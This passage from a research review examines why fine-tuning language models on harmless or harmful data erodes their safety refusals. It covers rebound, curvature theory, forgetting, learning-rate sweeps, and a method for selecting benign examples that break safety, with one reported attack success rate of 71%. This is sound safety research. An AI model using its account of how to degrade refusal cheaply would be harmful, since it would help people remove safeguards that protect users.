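Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. One is resistance, meaning that it is easier to move a model back toward its pretrained state than further away from it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B on a dataset split into three equal parts, saving a checkpoint after each part. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa.

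The backward direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered everyday instructions (Alpaca), truthful answers (TruthfulQA) and safety data (BeaverTails). Between the first two checkpoints of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward, but other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss is also weak evidence of a backward pull, because the loss depends on how predictable the target answers are, and earlier checkpoints may produce more predictable answers.

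The other consequence is rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. The team trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe or positive training started out better but declined faster when trained on a small amount of the opposite data, and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off.

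The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models, which were tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints that had seen more pretraining data. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained on negative reviews and then on positive ones, so rebound doesn't seem specific to safety or to desirable behavior.

These experiments share a weakness with other tests that use harmful fine-tuning. The second stage always trained the model on the opposite of what it had just learned, so we should expect a fast initial drop regardless of the pretraining. That alone would not explain the more surprising result that models with more safe training ended up worse.

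The theorem doesn't clearly explain it either. It compares two datasets within one model, not two models with different amounts of alignment data. Adding alignment data lowers $k$, which should narrow the difference in sensitivity between the two datasets. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity from datasets to single training examples. It proposes that most of the reversion is triggered by the examples with the largest gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the target answers. This brings the theory closer to the ordinary account of gradients, which doesn't require a separate restoring force.

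### Rebound and driving forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how a single training step changes the probability of an aligned answer, which it calls the alignment score, $S$. "Aligned" can mean any property that a judge can check, such as being safe, positive in tone or even deliberately bad.

The simplest case is a model that answers with a single token, where some tokens count as aligned and the rest do not. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the logits of tokens that are more common in the training data than in the model's own output, and lowers the logits of tokens that are less common. Converting the new logits back into probabilities and adding up the aligned tokens gives, for a small learning rate $\eta$,

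$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{-\, S\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of token $i$ in the training data, $a_i$ is its probability among the model's aligned answers, and $b_i$ is its probability among the non-aligned ones. The driving force is positive when the data look more like the model's aligned answers than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current output. The sum $\sum a_i^2$ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It equals 1 if they are all the same token and 1/4 if they are spread evenly over four tokens.

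The formula uses an identity kernel, which means that training on one token does not directly change the logits of the others. Suppose that the model is 90% aligned, the learning rate is 0.1, the non-aligned answers are spread evenly over four tokens and the driving force is zero:

| Aligned answers | $\sum a_i^2$ | Rebound force | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 1 | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875 | −0.0079 |
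| Spread over four tokens | 0.25 | −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.200 | −0.0018 |

The model with one stock reply loses alignment more than four times as fast. Part of that difference arises because setting the driving force to zero requires data with 20% aligned answers in the first row but 50% in the second. If the data had 50% aligned answers in both rows, divided among the tokens as in the model's own output, the changes would be −0.0045 and −0.0018, so narrowness would still speed up the loss, but only by a factor of about 2.5.

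The rebound force can also push the score up. If the model in the second row were only 10% aligned, the force would be +0.2. On this account, a strongly misaligned model is as unstable as a strongly aligned one.

The formula does not include the pretrained model, although the name "rebound" suggests a pull toward it. The rebound force pushes $S$ toward the point where $S\sum a_i^2 = (1-S)\sum b_i^2$, which is 20% in the first row and 50% in the second, regardless of what the model did before alignment. If the training data exactly matched the model's own output, the driving force would cancel the rebound force and nothing would change. The two forces are parts of one ordinary gradient update, so the formula describes forgetting and reversal equally well.

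For full answers to real prompts, the identity matrix is replaced by a matrix called the kernel, which measures how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's output on another. Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, and they keep only the terms that are linear in the learning rate. Their main formula covers supervised fine-tuning but not preference or reinforcement learning.

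### The two-stage experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. They chose base models to avoid interference from earlier alignment and first trained them briefly on Alpaca so they could follow instructions. They then trained each model toward a goal and afterward away from it, with 8,192 examples per stage and three random seeds. They left Qwen3 out of the safety tests because the released base model already shows signs of safety alignment.

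In the safety test, the researchers trained the models on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts and then on unsafe ones. The safety rate soon dropped back to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. They ran the reverse test with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad data, such as wrong advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehavior. Models trained on film reviews reverted just as quickly in both directions.

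The quick recovery of misaligned models is evidence against the idea that models have a special tendency to become harmful. It is consistent with a general tendency to revert to earlier behavior, and with the forgetting of any recent, brief change. But here too, the second stage of training directly opposed the first, and that strong pressure could explain much of the speed.

The test of narrowness is more informative because it included training without harmful content. The team took the harmful prompts that Qi and colleagues had written in 2023 and paired them with four kinds of safe answer:

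- One fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- Ten stock refusals, chosen at random
- Varied safe answers written by Qwen3-8B
- The same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic or technical

Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety rates. When the team then trained the models on unsafe answers, those with narrower safety training lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. The same thing happened when the team used Alpaca instead of unsafe answers, as the theory predicts. Developers who train a model on a single stock refusal may therefore make its safety easier to lose, even when customers fine-tune it on harmless data.

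That result has several limits. Huang and colleagues treat Alpaca as unrelated to safety, so that training on it isolates the rebound force. But the models had trained on Alpaca just before their safety training, so this returned them to the data of the previous stage. In the full formula, the rebound and driving forces also depend on the same kernel. If training on Alpaca hardly affects the output on harmful prompts, both forces should be weak. The safety training and the safety test used the same prompts, so the experiment shows little about whether the models would refuse new requests. Finally, ordinary forgetting could also explain the finding, since a model that has learned one opening sentence may have only a weak connection between harmful requests and refusal.

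Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model returns to its earlier state when its behavior returns to its starting level, as a simple reading of elasticity would suggest. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the starting level. They then measured the average log-probability per token that it assigned to the original safe answers, where a value closer to zero means a higher probability. In one run, this was −1.376 for the model without safety training, −1.152 for the model that had first received 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 for the one that had received 1,024 steps.

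These models were about equally unsafe, but those with longer safety training still assigned higher probability to the safe answers. A third stage of the experiment made use of this difference by training the models on the safety data again. A pull toward pretraining alone does not explain the difference, and Huang and colleagues connect it to the standard theory of forgetting in linear models, in which training on a new task changes only the parts of the old solution that the new task uses.

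### How curvature can steer an unrelated task

Springer and colleagues calculate that random steps would almost never hit the few directions that refusal depends on. They propose that the first steps of training on math problems do miss those directions, but that the curvature of the *math* loss then turns later steps toward them.

A toy model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. Its task loss is $-x + xy$ and its safety loss is $50y^2$, so refusal depends only on $y$. At the start, the gradient of the task loss is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step increases $x$ without affecting refusal. Once $x$ is positive, lowering $y$ also reduces the task loss, so training begins to lower $y$. After a short time $t$, $x \approx t$ and $y \approx -t^2/2$, which makes the safety loss about $12.5\,t^4$. This is 0.00125 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $t = 0.2$, so doubling the training time multiplies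 the safety loss by 16.

The general theorem needs three conditions, which together form what Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The skill depends mainly on a small number of directions, and its loss curves sharply along them. Fisher information measures this curvature, as in elastic weight consolidation.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the new task is nearly perpendicular to those directions at the start. Its component along them is at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
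- **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the gradient of the new task turns toward the sensitive directions. The strength of this effect, weighted by the curvature of the skill, is at least $\gamma$.

The derivation treats training as a smooth path in time instead of a series of steps. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at the aligned model $\theta^*$, and $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, the path begins as

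$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction and the second is the bend. In the sensitive directions, the first contributes at most about $\varepsilon t$, because of the initial orthogonality, while the second contributes at least $\gamma t^2/2$. The bend becomes the larger term after about $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$. Since the loss of the skill is half the square of the movement, weighted by curvature, it then grows as about $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. This growth is very slow at first and then very fast, so it might look like a sudden collapse to someone who checks the model only occasionally.

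The proof has a gap. It subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a loss of order $t^4$, and for small $t$ the error is larger. The gap looks fixable, because the theorem measures loss as a divergence between the old and new outputs, which can never be negative. This rules out a cubic term if the initial direction has exactly no first-order effect on the skill. But the paper does not make this argument, so the fourth power is better treated as a plausible early pattern than as a proven law.

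The theorem also assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers for the skill in question, so that it starts at a minimum of the safety loss. A real assistant trained on a mix of goals may not reach that minimum. Damage could then grow in proportion to $t$, which could hide any fourth-power growth in the early steps.

### Evidence for the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions in each module carried most of the curvature, as the first condition requires. They did not show that this concentration is specific to safety, and they note that it is common in loss landscapes.

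They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. A language model graded the answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, all weights | Llama-3.2, LoRA | Llama-3.2, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
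| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred math problems damaged Qwen3's safety almost as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but had little or no effect on Llama's. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, although the math problems and the summaries did not change Llama when it was trained with LoRA. The learning rate for Qwen3 was $10^{-4}$, five times the rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2 in 2023, so Qwen3's loss of safety may be due as much to the settings as to the data.

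To connect the damage to the geometry, Springer and colleagues calculated how far each completed update extended into the high-curvature directions for safety. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful data and the two sets of bad advice than for most of the benign data. However, it did not pick out 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA introduces new directions that the original Fisher information misses.

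The overlap score supports the idea that damaging updates move into sensitive directions, but not the claim that curvature steers them there. An update that pointed into those directions from the first step would produce the same final overlap. The researchers did not measure the coupling $\gamma$, which they considered too computationally demanding, and did not check whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

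Guo and colleagues describe a different change in curvature. They found that alignment makes the safety loss flatter than in the baseline model, and that benign fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness in the late layers. A Fisher estimate made before fine-tuning may therefore miss directions that become sensitive during training. Springer and colleagues extend their theorem to sensitive directions that rotate during training, but only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

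### Ordinary forgetting is also directed

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in networks with no safety training, learning new tasks damages earlier abilities by moving along the few directions those abilities depend on. If fine-tuning damages safety in the same way, the damage may not mean that anything is targeting safety.

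In one experiment, image classifiers were trained on one group of categories from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures, and then on another. At the start of the new task, nearly 10% of the update, measured by squared length, lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old task's loss curved most sharply. That is more than 150 times the share expected by chance. The result held for three network designs, for handwritten digits with randomly rotated inputs, and even when the old task was recognizing images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

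When the old task is at a minimum, Peng and colleagues write the forgetting as

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\bar{h}$$

where $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is the length of the update and $\bar{h}$ is the average curvature of the old task's loss over all directions. The factor $\alpha$ compares the update with a random one of the same length. It is 1 on average for random updates, which gives the negligible damage that Springer and colleagues calculated. In the experiments it was around 1,000. Random changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting, so the direction of the update made the difference.

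The slope of the old task's loss explained little of the damage and sometimes predicted an improvement. Ordinary forgetting can therefore be strongly directed even when the new task does not push against the old one, as a reversal would.

Peng and colleagues propose that this happens because the network has multiple layers. The gradient for each layer combines signals from the layers below with errors passed back from the layers above. After training on the old task, those other layers respond strongly to only a few patterns, so the gradients of any new task have to pass through the same patterns, and the old task is most sensitive to changes in them. In a single-layer network, where gradients have no other layers to pass through, $\alpha$ stayed small. It jumped when the researchers added a second layer and kept the data the same.

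An experiment by Peng and colleagues supports this account. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and used an existing method that keeps updates away from input patterns the old tasks rely on. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points. When they also kept updates away from the corresponding error patterns, the average drop was 1.4 points. This change lowered $\alpha$ but did not reduce the length of the updates or the curvature of the old tasks, so the improvement came from changing the updates' direction.

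The mathematical explanation covers only linear networks, random rotations of the data and the first step of the new task, and nobody in this work tested a large language model or refusal. If the mechanism does carry over, the initial orthogonality that Springer and colleagues assume would be uncommon, because the gradient of a new task would already overlap with the sensitive directions at the first step. Damage would then initially grow with the square of the training time, not the fourth power. Refusal would share this weakness with every other skill that depends on a few sharp directions.

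## Experiments that vary the learning rate and length of training

Models usually lose more safety behavior when they are fine-tuned at a higher learning rate. All three accounts predict this, because a higher rate moves the parameters further in the same number of steps, whether the movement disturbs refusal or reverses earlier training. A model trained at a higher rate also tends to learn more of the new task, so it is fairer to compare runs that learned the task about equally well. If the model trained at the lower rate still refuses, then learning the task did not require losing refusal. That would be evidence against the version of targeted reversal in which the task itself trains the model to refuse less.

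The loss of safety also needs to be compared with the loss of other skills at equal gain on the new task, but most learning-rate studies do not report this comparison. Suppose that two runs both raise a model's math score by 20 points, and that the high-rate run lowers safety and instruction following by 20 points each. If the low-rate run lowers each by 2 points, forgetting or general reversion is enough to explain the losses. If it lowers safety by 15 points and instruction following by 2, training on the new task probably acts against refusal in particular.

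### Studies that mainly measured safety

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a higher learning rate and smaller batches made Llama-2 less safe when they fine-tuned it on Alpaca. The higher rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$, two and a half times the recommended one, and the batches held 16, 32 or 64 examples. They attributed the extra damage to larger and less stable updates. But the number of epochs was fixed, so smaller batches also meant more steps, and they did not compare models that had learned Alpaca equally well.

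Their experiments with ten identity-changing conversations show the effect of training length more clearly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2 changed sooner, reaching 54.2% after three epochs and 72.1% after five, then falling to 68.2% after ten. Each epoch was a single step for Llama-2, so three steps were enough for more than half of its answers to receive the highest harmfulness score.

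Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples selected for their power to damage safety. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Comparing models on the plateau reveals little, because they have already lost most of their refusals.

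Guan and colleagues also gave the damaged model a second round of training, on 2,000 examples of either Dolly or clinical questions and answers. Much of the harmfulness persisted. With the clinical data, which differed more from the first round, harmfulness fell more sharply at higher learning rates. They attribute this to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting. The result fits forgetting, which predicts that a higher rate will weaken recently learned behavior even when that behavior is harmful. However, the harmfulness score depends on what the answers contain, so a model that had picked up a clinical style might score lower without refusing more often.

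Newer models show the same general effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models with LoRA on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, at learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$. In all three models, the higher rate substantially increased the loss of safety on most tasks. It also generally produced better task scores, so the comparison does not hold task improvement constant. These rates are not directly comparable with those for full fine-tuning, because in LoRA they apply to small added matrices and not to the original weights.

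Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. It was also the least safe before fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 65.5% on direct harmful requests, compared with 12.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A model that already answers most harmful requests is probably not near a minimum of the safety loss, so a low rate would protect it less. More simply, many of Mistral's remaining refusals may have been marginal, so that a small change was enough to make the model comply.

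*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that poor training choices, rather than an inherent conflict between safety and usefulness, often cause the loss of safety after benign fine-tuning. Its experiments used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and it reports that better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% while keeping the model useful. It also proposes adding a running average of the parameters to the optimizer to keep the model closer to its original weights. If most of the damage is avoidable, learning the task does not require it. But a low learning rate would also limit damage from a general reversion, so the result does not show which mechanism caused the remaining damage.

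### A sweep with nine earlier abilities

Joshi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much models lose for the same gain on a new task. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on three harmless tasks: 2,674 multiple-choice chemistry questions, 4,046 examples of choosing the right software tool and inputs, and 1,501 US bar exam questions with explanations. For each task they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates, from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64). They ran each combination for two epochs with three random seeds.

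They tracked nine earlier abilities. Seven were unrelated to safety: coding, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, and mathematics. The other two were refusing harmful prompts, measured with WildGuardTest, and refusing harmful requests disguised to get around refusal, measured with WildJailbreak.

Higher learning rates improved performance on the new task up to a point but caused more forgetting, and the last few points of improvement could come with a large loss of earlier abilities. In chemistry, choosing the setting with the best chemistry score, instead of the one with the best total of gain and retention, added 2.2 points on the new task but lowered the average score on earlier abilities by another 7.1 points.

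Joshi and colleagues also reran experiments in which other researchers had found severe forgetting, changing only the learning rate and batch size:

| Model and new task | Learning rate, batch size | Gain on new task | Change in earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
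| | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | $1 \times 10^{-4}$, 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| | $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |

For the Llama models, the last column averages five tests, two of which are WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. The Qwen average contains no safety tests. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge at the lower rate, it learned more than at the higher rate, and its average on those five tests rose slightly. Its safety scores could have fallen a lot only if the other three scores had risen a lot. So this model could learn a neutral task without a large loss of safety, which is what ordinary forgetting predicts for training at a low learning rate.

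Another experiment trained Qwen on chemistry and then on tool use, which allows a rough comparison between refusal and a harmless skill that the model had only just learned. When the second stage used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 32, the model forgot much of its chemistry. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, it learned tool use and kept the chemistry. A recently learned skill can therefore be very sensitive to the learning rate even if it is unrelated to safety. The experiment did not measure refusal, so it cannot show whether refusal or chemistry would have disappeared faster.

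### Losses skill by skill

The bar exam was the hardest task to learn without forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning gained at most 7.3 points on the exam when the average loss of earlier ability was kept within two points. The setting with the best combined result gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Some loss of earlier ability seemed to come with progress on this task, at least among the settings tested.

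Much of that damage was unrelated to safety. The table shows the best combined setting for the 7-billion-parameter model (learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$) and the related 14-billion-parameter model ($4 \times 10^{-5}$). "Share lost" is the drop in score divided by the original score.

| Earlier ability | 7B, before → after | Points lost | Share lost | 14B, before → after | Points lost | Share lost |
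|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 73.3 → 50.4 | 22.9 | 31% | 70.4 → 68.2 | 2.2 | 3% |
| Mathematics | 72.3 → 52.9 | 19.4 | 27% | 76.2 → 56.6 | 19.6 | 26% |
| Coding | 60.1 → 45.4 | 14.7 | 24% | 63.9 → 70.9 | none (+7.0) | none |
| WildGuardTest | 77.2 → 65.2 | 12.0 | 16% | 79.8 → 73.5 | 6.4 | 8% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 → 10.7 | 10.9 | 50% | 32.8 → 15.2 | 17.7 | 54% |
| Truthfulness | 47.9 → 39.3 | 8.6 | 18% | 51.8 → 43.0 | 8.8 | 17% |
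| General knowledge | 71.8 → 71.6 | 0.2 | under 1% | 78.9 → 78.7 | 0.2 | under 1% |

The smaller model lost more points on instruction following, mathematics and coding than on safety. This is evidence against a purely targeted reversal, which should leave those skills mostly intact. As a share of the original score, however, scores on the WildJailbreak safety test fell the most in both models. Neither measure is obviously better, because losing a point on a math test and losing a point on a refusal test do not represent the same amount of damage.

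The safety scores also include responses to harmless prompts. Joshi and colleagues used a judge model to assess each response and scored it against the dataset's label, but they did not report a separate result for harmful prompts. WildJailbreak's test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If a correct response means refusing the harmful prompts and answering the harmless ones, a model that answered everything would score about 9.5, only slightly below the smaller model's final score of 10.7.

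Assuming that the model answered all the harmless prompts both before and after training, its refusal rate on harmful ones fell from about 13% to about 1%. Under the same assumption, the larger model's rate fell from about 26% to about 6%. WildGuardTest also mixes harmful and harmless prompts, so its score may understate the loss of refusal too. A model that stopped refusing harmless prompts would gain points on these tests, which could hide some of the drop in its refusals of harmful ones.

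The larger model is better evidence for a loss specific to safety. After the bar-exam training, it followed instructions almost as well as before and coded better, but its WildJailbreak score fell by more than half. Forgetting can still explain this if the model's resistance to jailbreaks was weak to begin with. The model originally resisted only a minority of these prompts, which are designed to get past refusal, so it may have only narrowly refused the ones it did. The model also lost about a quarter of its math score, which a reversal of safety training would not explain.

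The gentler runs are also consistent with safety being somewhat more fragile than other skills. After chemistry training at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the smaller model lost 9.0 points on instruction following, 3.6 on WildJailbreak, and 2.1 each on WildGuardTest and mathematics, while its coding improved by 5.8 points. The larger model, trained at the same rate, lost 7.9 points on WildJailbreak but only 4.4 on instruction following and 1.1 on mathematics. The largest drop in points was therefore in instruction following for the smaller model and in jailbreak resistance for the larger one.

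The test format may explain part of the pattern. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require a written response, including both safety tests, fell by about 20 to 49 points on average, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8 points. A model may still know the right answer but have trouble producing it in the expected form. On the math test, for instance, a final answer counts only if it is in a particular format. Comparing refusal with multiple-choice knowledge can therefore make safety look unusually fragile for a reason unrelated to safety training.

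Joshi and colleagues also found that scores for most earlier abilities rose and fell together across all their settings. Three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and WildGuardTest) were enough to choose the same settings as all nine. This correlation fits a shared cause such as forgetting or general reversion, but it doesn't show how large each loss was. If refusal always fell three times as far as mathematics, the two would still be perfectly correlated. Some correlation is also inevitable when the settings range from a learning rate that barely changes the model to one that severely damages it.

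The team also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own answers. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is given the demonstrated answer, and the model learns to match the teacher's predictions. This method kept the average loss moderate over a wider range of learning rates, but high rates still caused severe forgetting.

After bar-exam training with this method, the smaller model lost only 2.3 points on mathematics, compared with 19.4 under ordinary fine-tuning, but it still lost 23.3 points on instruction following and 9.8 on WildJailbreak. General reversion would explain why instruction following and safety fell together, since both come from post-training. However, many models also get a good deal of post-training in mathematics, and the two safety tests fell by different amounts, with WildGuardTest down only 6.3 points.

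### Safety compared with helpfulness

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model on Alpaca at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. The model's safety score ended slightly lower at the higher rate, but its general helpfulness score dropped much further. A separate model assigned the helpfulness score based on answers to harmless requests.

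Taken at face value, that is the opposite of targeted reversal. But the researchers had first trained this model with their own method for making safety resistant to later fine-tuning, so its safety should have been unusually durable. Their safety score also measures how harmful the answers are, not whether the model refuses, so a model that can no longer write a useful answer to anything will look safer. The researchers noticed this in another model, whose harmfulness score fell because its general abilities had collapsed.

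They also ran 48 combinations of learning rate, dataset, number of epochs and training method (full fine-tuning or LoRA), and plotted the results against the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed. Safety and helpfulness both declined as the divergence grew, and helpfulness collapsed once it passed about 0.3 per token. Plotting against divergence is better than comparing learning rates alone because it partly controls for how much each run changed the model, but it doesn't control for what each run learned.

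### Why larger steps cause more forgetting

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with about a billion parameters, on a dataset of conversations. They compared models trained at different learning rates at points where they had reached the same training loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, which shows that higher rates do more damage not only because they make the model fit the new data more closely.

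Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions of the models' activations before and after fine-tuning. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated these directions further. They also found that as a single training step gets longer, the loss on the new data falls by less and less, but the rotation keeps growing roughly in proportion to the step's length.

A hypothetical example shows how larger steps can rotate a model's activations more for the same reduction in loss. Suppose every step of length $a$ lowers the loss by $a - a^2/2$ and rotates the activations by $a$ units, and that the rotations add up. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, and a step of 0.8 lowers it by 0.48. Eight small steps and three large ones both lower the loss by 1.44, but the small steps rotate the activations by 1.6 units in total and the large ones by 2.4, which is 50%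 more.

Rofin and colleagues found similar behavior in a much simpler network, where they could tell which features the old and new tasks used. Large steps erased more of the features that only the old task needed. If a model were fine-tuned on school math problems, those features would include refusal, but also habits such as ending recipes with a joke, so the mechanism does not single out safety. However, they did not test refusal, and most of their models had between one and three billion parameters.

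Forgetting also increased with the sharpness of the starting model, as it did with the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and the models that Rofin and colleagues examined became sharper as the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after later fine-tuning jumped at the point in pretraining where the rate began to fall. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that a fine-tuning learning rate that was safe in a published study may damage a different model.

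The total distance the weights move is a poor guide to the damage. Joshi and colleagues tracked this distance in several ways and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. The direction must matter a great deal, as Peng and colleagues found in image classifiers. The loss on the new task did not indicate the damage either, so a developer who monitors only the new task could miss it.

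Shorter training cannot replace a lower learning rate. In the severe cases, Joshi and colleagues saw forgetting begin early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. A third epoch at a low rate improved chemistry performance modestly and changed retention little, but it did not match the best gains from higher rates. At rates below the one where forgetting became catastrophic, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger batches, probably because they took more steps per epoch, and they forgot no more.

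That last result seems to contradict the 2023 tests, in which smaller batches made Llama-2 less safe. The studies used different models and data, and Qi and colleagues tried the smaller batches at a relatively high learning rate, where the extra steps may have done more harm. The data could also matter. When Guan and colleagues hid a small share of damaging examples among 2,000 from Dolly, smaller batches made the model substantially more harmful. In a small batch, each damaging example makes up a larger part of the training step.

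## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

To test whether the loss of safety depends on what the fine-tuning data teach, researchers have ranked harmless examples, trained copies of a model on equal numbers of them, and compared how often each copy still refuses harmful requests. If the content matters, some harmless examples should do much more damage than others. If fine-tuning damaged safety only by moving the parameters, the content would hardly matter, and a hundred recipes would do as much damage as a hundred math problems that moved the model equally far.

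### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for which examples in Alpaca and Dolly caused the loss of safety that Qi and colleagues had found. They removed examples containing malicious prompts, explicitly harmful content or refusals. They then used Llama-2-7B-Chat to rank the rest by similarity to ten harmful requests with compliant answers.

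One ranking, representation matching, compares the model's internal state at the last token of each answer. The other, gradient matching, applies the slope term from the single-step calculation to pairs of examples. The score for an example $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = g(z) \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z) \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for the ten harmful requests with compliant answers and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for the same requests with safe replies. The team used only the first ten tokens of each answer.

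They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, for 25 steps, and tested it on 520 harmful instructions. The attack success rate here is the share of answers to which GPT-3.5 gave the worst grade, averaged over five runs:

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest-ranked, by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 highest-ranked, by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
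| 100 lowest-ranked, by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, so the worst harmless examples in Alpaca did as much damage as harmful ones. One epoch on all of Alpaca takes about 400 steps but did only about half as much damage as 25 steps on the selected examples, so the damage doesn't depend only on the amount of training.

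The rankings were less reliable than the top scores suggest. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage on average than random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs. With representation matching on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than the highest-ranked ones (47.3% versus 18.3%).

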